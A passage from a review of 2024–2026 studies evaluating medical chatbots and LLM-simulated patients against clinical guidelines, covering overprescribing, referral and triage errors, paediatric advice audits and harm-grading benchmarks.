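| At least one unnecessary or unsuitable drug | 57.8% | 67.5% | 60.0% | 20.0% |

The scoring rules favoured long answers. A diagnosis counted as correct if any condition the chatbot named was right, and treatment counted as correct if any drug it recommended was right. ERNIE Bot recommended about four drugs per consultation and once recommended 14. If only the first diagnosis and the first drug count, its diagnosis score falls to 55.5% and its treatment score to 86.2%, still far above the doctors' scores.

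The drug rule may also be unfair to the doctors, who prescribed an average of 0.65 drugs per visit. A doctor who sent a patient with unstable angina straight to hospital without a prescription could have been giving good care but would have scored 0 for treatment.

Si and colleagues tested ERNIE Bot between December 2023 and April 2024, and the developers of all three models have since released much stronger ones. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how current chatbots perform. The method is still useful, and so is the finding that three models from different developers all recommended too much.

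### Counting unnecessary care

An audit that checked only for recommended care would have scored ERNIE Bot's drug advice at 94.3%. But 57.8% of consultations included at least one unnecessary or unsuitable drug, so at most 42.2% can have included suitable drugs and no others. The figure could be as low as 36.5%, if every consultation that lacked a suitable drug also had no unnecessary or unsuitable ones. By the same calculation, ChatGPT-4o's score falls from 100% to 32.5% and DeepSeek R1's from 100% to 40.0%. The doctors could have scored at most 10.0%, so the chatbots still score higher, but by a much smaller margin.

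An unnecessary drug can have side effects, and an unnecessary test costs money and may lead to further procedures. A chatbot cannot order either, but a user may buy the drug or ask a clinic for the test. Si and colleagues found that similar shares of the tests and drugs recommended by chatbots and doctors were unnecessary. The chatbots therefore made more unnecessary recommendations mainly because they recommended more tests and drugs overall. An audit should report both how many consultations contained something unnecessary and what share of all recommendations was unnecessary, because the first figure rises with the number of recommendations per consultation.

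Newer models also err in both directions. In *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models played a GP who could question and examine a simulated patient, order tests, and then either treat the patient or refer them to a specialist or an emergency department. The 485 test cases came from real GP records. In 201 cases the patient needed a referral, and in the other 284 a GP could safely treat them.

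| Model | Needed referrals missed | Unnecessary referrals | Average cost of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.1% | 13.4% | $218 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.2% | 27.8% | $253 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.2% | 38.4% | $147 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.8% | 41.5% | $231 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 40.3% | 71.8% | $34 |

Ranking these five models on only one type of referral error would hide how often they made the other. Kimi K2.6 missed the fewest referrals but referred most of the patients whom a GP could have treated, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the fewest unnecessary referrals but missed three of every four patients who needed a specialist.

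The models' choices had little to do with who needed a referral. GPT-5.4 referred 48.8% of the patients who needed it and 38.4% of those who did not. A model that never referred anyone would have been right in 58.6% of cases, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better (60.2%). The models may have judged poorly, but the standard may also be hard to predict. Two senior physicians confirmed every case, but Chen, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that referral customs differ between institutions, and no doctor took the same test.

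*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues that tested ChatGPT Health, a product for the public, on written cases. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies, and care that was too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

### Different care for the same symptoms

Because the patients in Si's study gave the same scripted answers about their symptoms, the researchers could test whether other facts about them changed the advice. ERNIE Bot recommended an average of 4.45 drugs to wealthier patients and 3.73 to poorer ones. It also requested slightly more tests for the wealthier patients (3.26 compared with 2.93). The wealthier patients' diagnoses were no more accurate, and they were not significantly more likely to receive a suitable drug.

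The chatbot diagnosed 82.3% of the 65-year-olds correctly and 72.4% of the 55-year-olds. Sex, household registration and place of residence made no significant difference.

The study compared eight outcomes across six patient characteristics, making 48 comparisons. Two or three of these would be expected to reach the usual threshold for significance by chance. The age difference (*p* = 0.021) could be one of them, but the difference in drugs by wealth (*p* < 0.001) is much less likely to be.

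Si and colleagues note that real patients who can pay more also often receive more care, so the model may have learned this pattern from its training data. Recommending cheaper treatment to someone who mentions being poor can be reasonable, since patients can't use a drug they can't afford. But the extra drugs for wealthier patients brought no measurable benefit. Any audit with scripted patients can check for this pattern by changing one fact about the patient and repeating the conversation.

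### Psychiatrists as patients

Psychiatry is a hard test of questioning because patients may conceal the most important facts, or not realise that they matter. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) compared the original version of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, with a version that had practised on simulated patients. The second version was trained through reinforcement learning, a method that rewarded it for better interviews. Most of the researchers work at Google.

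Thirty-two psychiatrists played the patients in text conversations. They tested both versions of the model on each of the 60 cases, for a total of 120 conversations. The psychiatrists held back crucial facts, such as an earlier treatment that had failed, until the model had built some trust and asked about them. A separate panel of 15 psychiatrists then graded the transcripts without knowing which version had produced them.

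| Result | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate list of possible diagnoses | 33.3% | 68.3% |
| Comprehensive and appropriate treatment | 26.7% | 46.7% |
| Inappropriate treatment recommended | 20.0% | 11.7% |
| Median number of turns taken by the model | 8 | 60 |

The panel scored the trained model higher in 46 of the 60 cases. The largest improvements were in taking the history, which fits the much longer interviews. The difference in inappropriate treatment could be due to chance. Even the trained model failed to recommend comprehensive, appropriate treatment in more than half of its conversations. No psychiatrist interviewed the same patients, so it is unclear how far either version falls short of a specialist.

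The researchers also ran 127 cases, including these 60, with simulated patients. The trained model left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of those interviews, and the original model did so in 96.9%. Interviews counted even if they missed only one such question, so these percentages don't measure how often the models made dangerous errors. Schmidgall and colleagues point out that a filter on the model's output cannot catch these omissions, because there is no harmful text to block when the model fails to ask a question.

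### Language models as patients

Psychiatrists' time is expensive, so most conversation tests use a language model as the patient. Developers use these simulated patients to find faults before releasing a product to the public. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes this practice in Kenya, South Africa and India for triage chatbots, which advise people how urgently they need care. It still recommends monitoring after release, because real conversations are longer and more varied than simulated ones.

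Chen, Liu and colleagues built their simulated patients from 2,428 GP records. They used a language model to sort each record into symptoms, history, examination findings and test results, and removed the diagnosis and treatment so that the patient could not reveal them. They then gave each patient a personality (impatient or distrustful, for example), a level of English, a good or poor memory and a degree of confusion. GPT-4o-mini played the patients. A confused patient with a poor memory might leave out an important illness unless the model being tested asked about it directly.

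Two senior physicians checked 32 of the conversations against the original records. They judged 96.9% of the patient's turns consistent with the record and 93.8% plausible for a real patient, and found that the patient kept to the assigned character in 87.5% of conversations. Their ratings agreed closely (kappa 0.81 to 0.98).

These results are good, but they concern each reply or conversation separately, so a simulator could pass the same check by producing a thousand believable patients who were all nearly alike. The physicians also did not compare the simulated patients with recordings of real ones.

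Studies have found that simulators behave differently from people. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same questions that clinicians had asked human actors in 21 respiratory cases. The actors used about 13 words per reply. Two models came close, but several used around 40 and one used 90. All ten hesitated less than the actors and kept more closely to the clinician's question. Outside medicine, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. The simulators were too cooperative, so the tested systems succeeded more often with them than with people.

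Schmidgall and colleagues measured the effect in psychiatry by repeating their 60 cases with a simulated patient in place of the psychiatrist. The same LLM judge scored both sets of conversations on a scale from 0 to 1. With simulated patients, both versions of the model scored higher, and the trained version's advantage grew from 0.21 to 0.34. Its median interview length fell from 60 turns to 16. The simulated conversations correctly showed which version was better, but they exaggerated the difference and poorly predicted which cases had improved most (a correlation of 0.14). Training had used the same simulator, which may explain part of the exaggeration.

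### Patients who have every symptom

*The Average Patient* (2026) tested whether simulated psychiatric patients differ from one another as much as real ones do. One of its measures was the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that rates nine symptoms from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Two people with the same total can have quite different illnesses. One may sleep badly and have lost interest in everything, while the other feels worthless and cannot concentrate.

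The researchers told 17 models to answer as a person with mild, moderate, moderately severe or severe depression, and compared the answers with those of real people who had the same total scores. Across several questionnaires, the simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than the real ones. At PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, at least 99% of the simulated patients reported all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts, compared with 47% to 62% of the real people.

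People are much better at this kind of pretence. In another dataset, students told to fake an injury for money answered "not at all" about 90% as often as injured students with the same total score. Every model playing an injured student gave that answer less than 40% as often.

The uniformity matters for testing because a good assessment also establishes which symptoms a patient does not have. When simulated patients received the symptoms of a real person, they lacked 18.8% of the eight symptoms on average. An AI interviewer was right about whether a symptom was present 96% to 98% of the time, while an interviewer that always reported every symptom would have scored 81%. When the patients received only a severity, they lacked almost no symptoms, so either interviewer would have scored nearly 100%.

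The simulated patients also overstated their symptoms. Those told they had mild depression had a median PHQ-9 total of 12, which is in the moderate range. Guidelines recommend different treatment for different severities, so a chatbot that correctly recognised moderate depression and advised accordingly could lose marks because the case was labelled "mild".

Using larger models, writing longer biographies and reminding the model that people differ did not solve the lack of variety among simulated patients. Giving the model a real person's symptoms and letting it choose only the words worked best, restoring half to two-thirds of the variation in interviews. The simulated patients that Chen, Liu and colleagues built from GP records already follow this principle, but nobody has measured their variety in the same way.

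### Members of the public with a chatbot

A simulated patient provides information, but a real user also has to understand the answer and decide what to do. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had led to their choice.

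Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions, so the standard was these doctors' judgement rather than a published guideline. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. They also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models.

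| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

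Participants with a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone and in 68.6% of conversations with participants, but participants named one in less than 34.5% of their final answers (first three rows of the table). More information was therefore lost after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition than before.

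The earlier loss came partly from what participants typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those, the participant added symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steered the chatbot away from other causes. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

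The chatbots' suggestions help explain the later loss. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, and only 34.0% of those were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions. An answer that lists the right condition among several others would pass many checklists, but it leaves the user with the hardest part, choosing among them.

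Better communication alone would not have been enough, because even with the full scenario the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time on average. The participants were healthy people acting out a scenario for £2.25. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and describe it worse. The data are from August to October 2024, and newer models may ask better questions.

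Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with language models. These simulated users chose the right course of action in 57.3% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, both well above the results for people. They were also unnaturally consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose correctly or none did. How often they named a relevant condition did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult. A developer who had tested a chatbot only with simulated users would have expected much better results than the public achieved.

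Having the chatbot lead the interview can reduce the earlier loss. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with symptoms of their own to five versions of a Google chatbot. The four versions that asked follow-up questions before suggesting diagnoses were significantly more accurate than the one that let the user lead the conversation. Versions that used standard medical questions included the right diagnosis in their top five in 77.5% of cases, compared with 72.1% for those that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The right diagnosis was the one participants said a clinician had given them.

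Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses but did not measure what users understood or did next. Their results show that better questions can draw out much of the information users leave out, but not whether users can pick the right condition from a list of five.

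## Paediatric advice in test questions and in real use

A parent who asks a chatbot about a sick child is describing someone else's symptoms and may overlook a warning sign. A one-year-old cannot say that her stomach hurts, so the parent reports that she cries and refuses food. The right answer also depends more on age for children than for most adults. Ibuprofen and chlorpheniramine, an antihistamine, are ordinary medicines for older children, but *Real-World Use and Expert-Guided Optimization* (Wei, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese paediatric assistant that recommended ibuprofen for a baby under six months old and chlorpheniramine for an 18-month-old.

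How much vitamin D a baby needs is a routine question, but the answer depends on the baby's age, skin colour, illnesses and medicines, whether it was born early, whether it drinks breast milk or formula, and which country's guideline applies (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*).

Guidelines also leave more gaps for children because the evidence is often more limited, as the many I statements among the USPSTF's paediatric recommendations showed. To score an answer about a child, researchers may therefore have to combine several guidelines or use an older edition.

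### Parents' questions put to public chatbots

Researchers have mostly tested paediatric advice one disease at a time. Dinç, Akay and Ates (2026), in *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, chose a disease in which the immune system destroys platelets, the cell fragments that stop bleeding. Most affected children recover within months. The American Society of Hematology's 2019 guideline therefore bases treatment mainly on how much a child bleeds, and favours observation over drugs if there is little or no bleeding. A parent may find this hard to accept after hearing that their child has 5,000 platelets per microlitre, far below the threshold of 100,000 usually used to define the disease.

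On 16 May 2026, a volunteer from outside healthcare asked the free versions of GPT-5.3-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each of 40 questions once. Three doctors scored the answers without seeing the models' names. Average concordance was almost the same across the three models, between 4.72 and 4.80 out of 5. The guideline did not fully cover some of the questions, so the doctors also used recommendations from the 2011 edition.

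The doctors judged 2 of the 120 answers unsafe, both from Gemini. One advised withholding a booster of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine from a child whose illness had followed vaccination. The guideline recommends testing the child's immunity and vaccinating if it is too low. The other answer suggested that doctors often recommend autoimmune blood tests for these children, although the main one is unnecessary in typical cases under the guideline. Gemini still had the highest total score because the doctors found its answers clearer, more complete and more empathetic. Two unsafe answers are too few to rank the models by safety, since a model with no unsafe answers in 40 could still have a true unsafe rate as high as 8.8%.

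Some departures from the guideline were less obvious. Claude said steroid treatment typically lasts two to four weeks, but the guideline recommends no more than seven days for children who need treatment for non-life-threatening bleeding. The doctors noted the difference but did not count the answer as unsafe, although a parent who expects a month of steroids is less likely to question a month-long prescription.

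The agreement between the doctors is surprisingly high. On six of the seven scales, including accuracy and concordance, all three gave identical scores to all 120 answers, although they worked separately and had not practised on sample answers. On the seventh, empathy, they agreed fully on fewer than half of the answers. Dinç and colleagues checked the raw data and suggest that the coarse scale and generally high scores explain the identical ratings. But GPT-5.3-mini's accuracy scores did vary. Their average and spread imply about eight 4s and thirty-two 5s, so all three doctors must have given 4s to the same answers. Another panel would probably agree less often.

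Shi and colleagues found a higher rate of unsafe answers when they asked five chatbots 44 questions about vitamin D deficiency, which can cause rickets, a softening of the bones, in May 2026. A majority of five raters judged 20 of the 220 answers (9.1%) unsafe. Chatbots attributed vague symptoms to a lack of vitamin D, recommended testing too broadly, treated disputed cut-offs for blood levels as fixed, and gave parents signs to use in diagnosing bone disease themselves. Because guidelines differ on doses and cut-offs, the raters accepted any clinically appropriate answer that acknowledged uncertainty where necessary. The study therefore measured agreement less strictly than one based on a single guideline.

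Doubao gave six unsafe answers and ChatGPT two, though the difference could be due to chance. Doubao also scored highest for overall quality, so a high quality score did not guarantee safety.

Only one of the 44 questions was about an emergency and only one was about an overdose, so the 9.1% is weak evidence about the mistakes that could do the most harm. Shi and colleagues also told every chatbot to say clearly when a child needed medical evaluation or urgent care, an instruction few parents would include.

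A similar study of hand, foot and mouth disease, *Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information*, asked five chatbots 20 questions and found 10 unsafe answers. Five were incomplete or too general about a vaccine against one of the viruses that cause the disease. Another told parents that a child was no longer contagious once the symptoms were gone, although the virus can remain in the stool for much longer. The raters considered none of the 10 a major risk.

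For hip dysplasia, in which the hip joint does not form properly, the main problem was missing information. *Comparing Chinese-language large language models for caregiver questions about developmental dysplasia* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in July 2025 on 53 questions in Chinese. Of these, 22 came from the 2023 Chinese guideline and 31 from medical websites and interviews with ten families. Six surgeons rated the answers on a five-point scale.

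| Measure of concordance, 22 guideline questions | DeepSeek-R1 | ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a median rating of 4 or 5 | 100% | 63.6% |
| Individual ratings of 4 or 5 | 85.6% | 68.2% |

DeepSeek's result in the first row is perfect even though one rating in seven was below 4. The surgeons agreed less about concordance (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about the clinical accuracy of the answers to the other 31 questions (0.83).

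In answers about surgery, both models sometimes left out how the child's age, the scans or the type of operation would affect the advice. Wang and colleagues noted these omissions informally but did not count them. Their prompt limited every answer to five sentences, which may have caused some of the omissions.

All four studies used few questions and collected only one answer per question from each chatbot. Specialists wrote or selected the questions, so they tend to name the disease. A parent who has just noticed bruises on a child's legs does not know to ask about immune thrombocytopenia. Wang and colleagues drew on interviews with families. Shi and colleagues drew on search trends and online forums but did not have any parents check the final wording.

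### The same question for 72 days

In *Large language models for tympanostomy patient education*, Bahethi, Lad and colleagues (2026) gave three AI products the same prompt every day from 1 August to 11 October 2025 to measure how much the answers changed. The prompt asked for advice about ear tubes, which surgeons place in a child's eardrums to treat repeated infections or trapped fluid. Once a week, they also split the request into four successive prompts. They scored the answers on a 12-point checklist from an American guideline and called the score "adherence".

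| Product | Average, daily prompt | Standard deviation | Trend over 72 days | Average, weekly prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o | 84.3% | 6.4 points | Down about 5.8 points | 76.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.6% | 5.7 points | No significant change | 88.1% |
| Google Search AI | 96.4% | 5.4 points | No significant change | 91.7% |

One point on the checklist is worth 8.3 percentage points, so scores usually stayed within about one checklist point of the average. A single answer from ChatGPT could easily have scored 75% or 92%. Asking only once would probably still have shown that ChatGPT did worse than the others, but the estimated gap could have been far off.

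The evidence that ChatGPT got worse is weak. The total decline was less than one checklist point, and with three products tested, one trend with a *p* value of 0.024 is not very surprising. Collecting several answers a day would have helped distinguish an unannounced change to the model from ordinary variation.

The checklist also measured only whether an answer mentioned a topic, so an invented complication rate would earn the same credit as a correct one. The daily prompt named most of the topics on the checklist, including risks, alternatives, precautions with water and follow-up, so high scores are unsurprising. The checklist might not have detected a dangerous error, and even if it had, such an error on three of the 72 days would hardly have affected the averages.

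*Evaluation of ChatGPT's reliability in answering questions about short stature* (Avancini and Longui, 2026) asked ChatGPT 36 questions about children who grow too slowly, each in three wordings, and repeated them after three months and after a year. Three specialists scored the answers against reference answers based on Brazilian textbooks. GPT-4 answered the first two rounds, and 28.7% of its scores changed between them (20.4% fell and 8.3% rose). GPT-4o answered the third round, in which 33.3% of scores were higher than in the first round and 18.5% were lower.

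The new model also recommended seeing a health professional much less often, in 34.3% of answers in the third round compared with 80.6% in the first and 85.2% in the second. A content score alone would have shown only an improvement. Many of the missing referrals may have been unnecessary, for example in answers that explained a term. But a delay in diagnosing a treatable cause, such as a lack of growth hormone, can reduce a child's adult height. Avancini and Longui do not report which kinds of question no longer led to a referral.

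### Conversations with a paediatric assistant in Chongqing

The study by Wei and colleagues is the closest AI counterpart to a chart audit of children's care. It covers Xiaoyi, a free assistant in the Chinese app WeChat, developed by the Children's Hospital of Chongqing Medical University and the company Zuoyi Tech. Xiaoyi used the language model Qwen3-32B and could look up clinical guidelines and the hospital's treatment protocols. It received the child's sex, date of birth and earlier conversations, but had no access to hospital records.

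Between April and December 2025, carers of 8,266 children started 16,074 conversations, 43.8% of them outside clinic hours. The children's median age was 4.2 years, and about two-thirds lived in Chongqing. The most common reason for starting a conversation was a symptom (48.8%), followed by help understanding a medical report (15.7%), advice on where to seek care (15.6%) and questions about medicines (10.5%). Fever appeared in 34.7% of the conversations about symptoms, and in 40.9% of those held between midnight and eight in the morning.

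For the audit, 40 paediatricians from the hospital reviewed a random sample of 1,000 conversations from April to June. The developers then revised the prompts, expanded the guideline collection and the tools, and added rules to check the answers. The paediatricians reviewed another 1,000 conversations from August to December. They rated each conversation as a whole and looked for faults in individual replies.

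| Fault, as a share of all replies | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation poorly suited to the child's age or situation | 6.7% | 3.0% |
| Unhelpful follow-up question | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| Failure to ask about important history | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Misunderstanding of what the carer wanted | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Inadequate diagnostic reasoning | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Diagnosis reached too early | 1.1% | 0.4% |
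| Other | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Any fault | 19.4% | 6.9% |

Paediatricians considered 61.4% of conversations clinically appropriate in the first sample and 87.4% in the second. The number they rated severely inappropriate fell from 28 to 9. Xiaoyi averages 60 conversations a day, so a rate of 9 in 1,000 would still mean about one severely inappropriate conversation every two days.

The remaining faults often concerned age. Xiaoyi gave feeding amounts or food textures that did not suit a baby's age, or asked questions that assumed a one-year-old could report a stomach ache. The errors with ibuprofen and chlorpheniramine did not recur in the second sample, but that sample probably included only about 105 conversations mainly about medicines, so such errors could still occur in up to about 3% of conversations like these.

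The size of the improvement is uncertain. Only one paediatrician rated each conversation, so nobody knows how often a second paediatrician would have disagreed. McGlynn and colleagues, by contrast, had some charts read twice. The paediatricians in Chongqing also knew which conversations came after the changes their own comments had prompted, and may have rated those more generously. Other updates and seasonal differences in illness could also have contributed to the improvement.

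The audit also did not measure concordance directly. The paediatricians used shared definitions of a good reply, but unlike the nurses who reviewed charts, they did not check each conversation against a list of guideline recommendations. They may have considered a reply appropriate even though it departed from a guideline, either because there was a good reason for the departure or because they did not remember the guideline.

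### Real questions compared with test questions

Most questions in the single-disease tests ask for an explanation of a disease the parent can already name. About half of the carers in Chongqing started with a symptom instead, and others sent a laboratory report or a photograph of a rash. Their conversations averaged 3.4 exchanges, and one had 49. Before the corrections, more than a third of Xiaoyi's faulty replies contained an unhelpful follow-up question or failed to ask about important history. A test that scores one answer to a complete question would miss most of these faults.

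*In the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Kkirgia, Magklara and colleagues, 2026) is a small study of breastfeeding advice from ChatGPT and Gemini. Both chatbots responded to five standard questions from a Greek public institute and five real cases from a hospital helpline. On the standard questions, they broadly agreed with the institute's answers and usually added warning signs and practical tips.

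The helpline's midwives had done much more than answer the five callers' opening questions. They asked about the mother's circumstances, listened for hesitation or crying, checked medical records where they could and, if necessary, arranged an examination or called back. The comparison put the chatbots at a disadvantage because Kkirgia and colleagues allowed them only one reply, and it produced no scores. It still illustrates how much of a real consultation takes place after the first question.

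### Audits of other stored conversations

Few researchers have checked stored health conversations against guidelines, and the largest such audit concerns adults. In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) built ten chatbots, each with access to one guideline, for German patients with rheumatic diseases. An LLM judge scored all 6,291 answers the chatbots gave over five months. It rated 45.0% as fully guideline-adherent, 44.2% partially adherent and 10.9% not adherent.

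These percentages are hard to use. An answer counted as adherent if the guideline passages the software retrieved supported it, so a correct answer from the model's general knowledge could lose marks. The judge rated 79.1% of answers as fully correct. An answer could also match the guideline but be out of date, such as one that said no drug of a certain type was approved for a spinal disease. More importantly, the judge's adherence ratings agreed only weakly with those of the one rheumatologist who checked them (0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement). The judge did much better on safety, but Wilhelmi and colleagues caution that a random sample of 100 answers contains too few dangerous ones to test whether it can find them.

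*Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) tested for this kind of miss. A language model sorted all 2,035 conversations from a German chatbot's first 129 days and rated 88.6% of them good. Specialists reviewed 45 of the suspicious conversations and confirmed five critical failures. In one, a user mentioned suicidal thoughts soon after being diagnosed, and the chatbot offered no crisis contacts.

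Two neurologists then read 100 randomly chosen conversations from the group rated good and found critical errors in four, including an inappropriate drug recommendation for dementia. If the same rate applies to all 1,803 conversations in that group, about 72 contained a critical error (95% interval about 29 to 177). An audit limited to flagged conversations would have found only five. The neurologists audited safety using clinical judgement and did not measure concordance with guidelines, but a guideline audit with an automated first stage could miss errors in the same way.

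### What stored conversations leave out

None of these audits could establish what happened to the patients. Wei and colleagues did not record whether a child recovered, saw a doctor or had a bad reaction to a medicine, and they do not report whether parents followed the advice. Lange and colleagues could not contact the user with suicidal thoughts because the service was anonymous, and they reviewed the conversations only after the study period ended. They kept the service anonymous because people may otherwise be less willing to mention such thoughts.

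Researchers can learn more about whether an AI's advice is followed when it advises a clinician, because a stored conversation with a parent usually ends before the parent decides what to do. In a trial described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised a serious alert. Clinicians had followed its advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

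Stored conversations also cover only the problems that parents mention. A chart audit can identify every child who was due a check or a treatment, including those who never received it. If a father asks only about his daughter's cough, an auditor reading the conversation cannot tell whether she has also missed a check-up.

The conversation may not contain enough information to determine which recommendation applied, even for the problem the parent raises. Suppose a mother writes that her baby has a fever and asks how much paracetamol to give. Xiaoyi's profile would include the baby's age but not its weight, which the dose may depend on. If the assistant names a dose without asking the weight, an auditor can mark the missing question as a fault but cannot tell whether the dose was right for that baby.

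## Whether agreement with guidelines means safe advice

None of the audits of stored conversations could establish whether the advice harmed anyone. Other studies ask experts to estimate how much harm could follow if somebody acted on an answer. These estimates can differ from concordance scores because some departures from a guideline are harmless and guidelines don't cover every danger. In the cirrhosis study by Liu and colleagues, for example, the clinicians judged 6 of the 17 answers with a major error unlikely to cause harm.

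### Grading the harm itself

*First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised 2026) tests AI systems on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care. Its developers changed details to hide the patients' identities and kept ten cases from each of ten specialties, such as cardiology and dermatology. They also made ten variants of each of the 100 cases, with changes that should not affect the advice.

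Language models proposed things a doctor might do in each case, both sensible and harmful, and physicians helped reduce these to 4,249 options. Three physicians from a panel of 29 then rated each case's options from 1 to 9, much as McGlynn's panels had rated audit indicators. The model being tested should recommend options rated 7 or higher and avoid those rated 3 or lower. Leaving out an option rated 9 counts as potentially severe harm, an 8 as moderate and a 7 as mild. Recommending an option rated 1, 2 or 3 counts as potentially severe, moderate or mild harm, respectively. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe.

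In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted badly to an immunotherapy infusion but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving it more slowly and with protective medicines.

The developers tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical references. Advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to mention a necessary test. Giving no advice would have counted as severe harm in 37% of cases. Every model did better than that, but the worst still had two-thirds as many cases of potentially severe harm.

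A guideline checklist is good at finding omissions, so these results partly support using concordance to measure safety. But a checklist with equal weights counts a missing cancer test the same as a missing leaflet, whereas the overall NOHARM score weights a severe error 24 times as heavily as a mild one.

The harm rates describe what could happen if a doctor treated the answer as complete. The LLM judge agreed with physicians (kappa 0.80) about as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.78), but it often scored an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without a reminder. The study also used puzzling cases that doctors had referred to specialists, so the rates do not apply directly to questions from the public.

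The judge compares an answer with the listed options, so it may not penalise a dangerous suggestion that nobody thought to list.

### Questions designed to draw out bad advice

Nicholas Tiller and colleagues reported a much higher error rate in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. In February 2025, they had asked five chatbots the same number of questions, 50, with ten on each of cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, experts judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, including 19.6% judged highly problematic.

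Tiller and colleagues chose fields in which misinformation is common and worded the questions to push chatbots towards it, so these figures do not mean that a chatbot gives bad advice half the time in everyday use. They acknowledge that this approach, which they describe as an "adversarial-like framework" (quoted in Patient Safety Learning, 2026), may have overestimated the problem. Such a test can show how a chatbot responds to a user who already believes a false claim. To estimate how often users get bad advice, researchers would also need to know how often people ask such questions.

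Open-ended questions accounted for 40 of the roughly 49 highly problematic answers. These questions usually called for a list, and each added item gave the chatbots another chance to include something harmful. The chatbots did best on vaccines and worst on nutrition.

All five models are now old. PsyPost lists them as ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Grok 2. ChatGPT 3.5 was released in November 2022 and was already old when Tiller and colleagues tested it. The other four were released between August and December 2024.

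*Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* summarises a study by Draelos and colleagues that found lower rates for questions in which patients sought medical advice. Between 21.6% and 43.2% of answers were problematic, depending on the chatbot, and 5% to 13% were unsafe. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), a journal editorial, gives examples of such failures. Chatbots left out emergency precautions for a miscarriage, recommended water for infants, and suggested that heartburn was probably harmless without considering the patient's history. A guideline checklist could include the first two, but to catch the third, a scorer would have to notice that the chatbot had reassured the user too early.

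### Emergencies in ChatGPT Health

Advice on how urgently someone needs care (triage) can recommend care that is too urgent or not urgent enough. The second error, under-triage, is usually more dangerous. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health product within days of its January 2026 launch. They wrote 60 cases and produced 16 versions of each, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a friend's remark that it was nothing serious. Three physicians set the correct level of care, using 85 guideline citations and their own expertise. The levels ran from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), with C meaning a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours.

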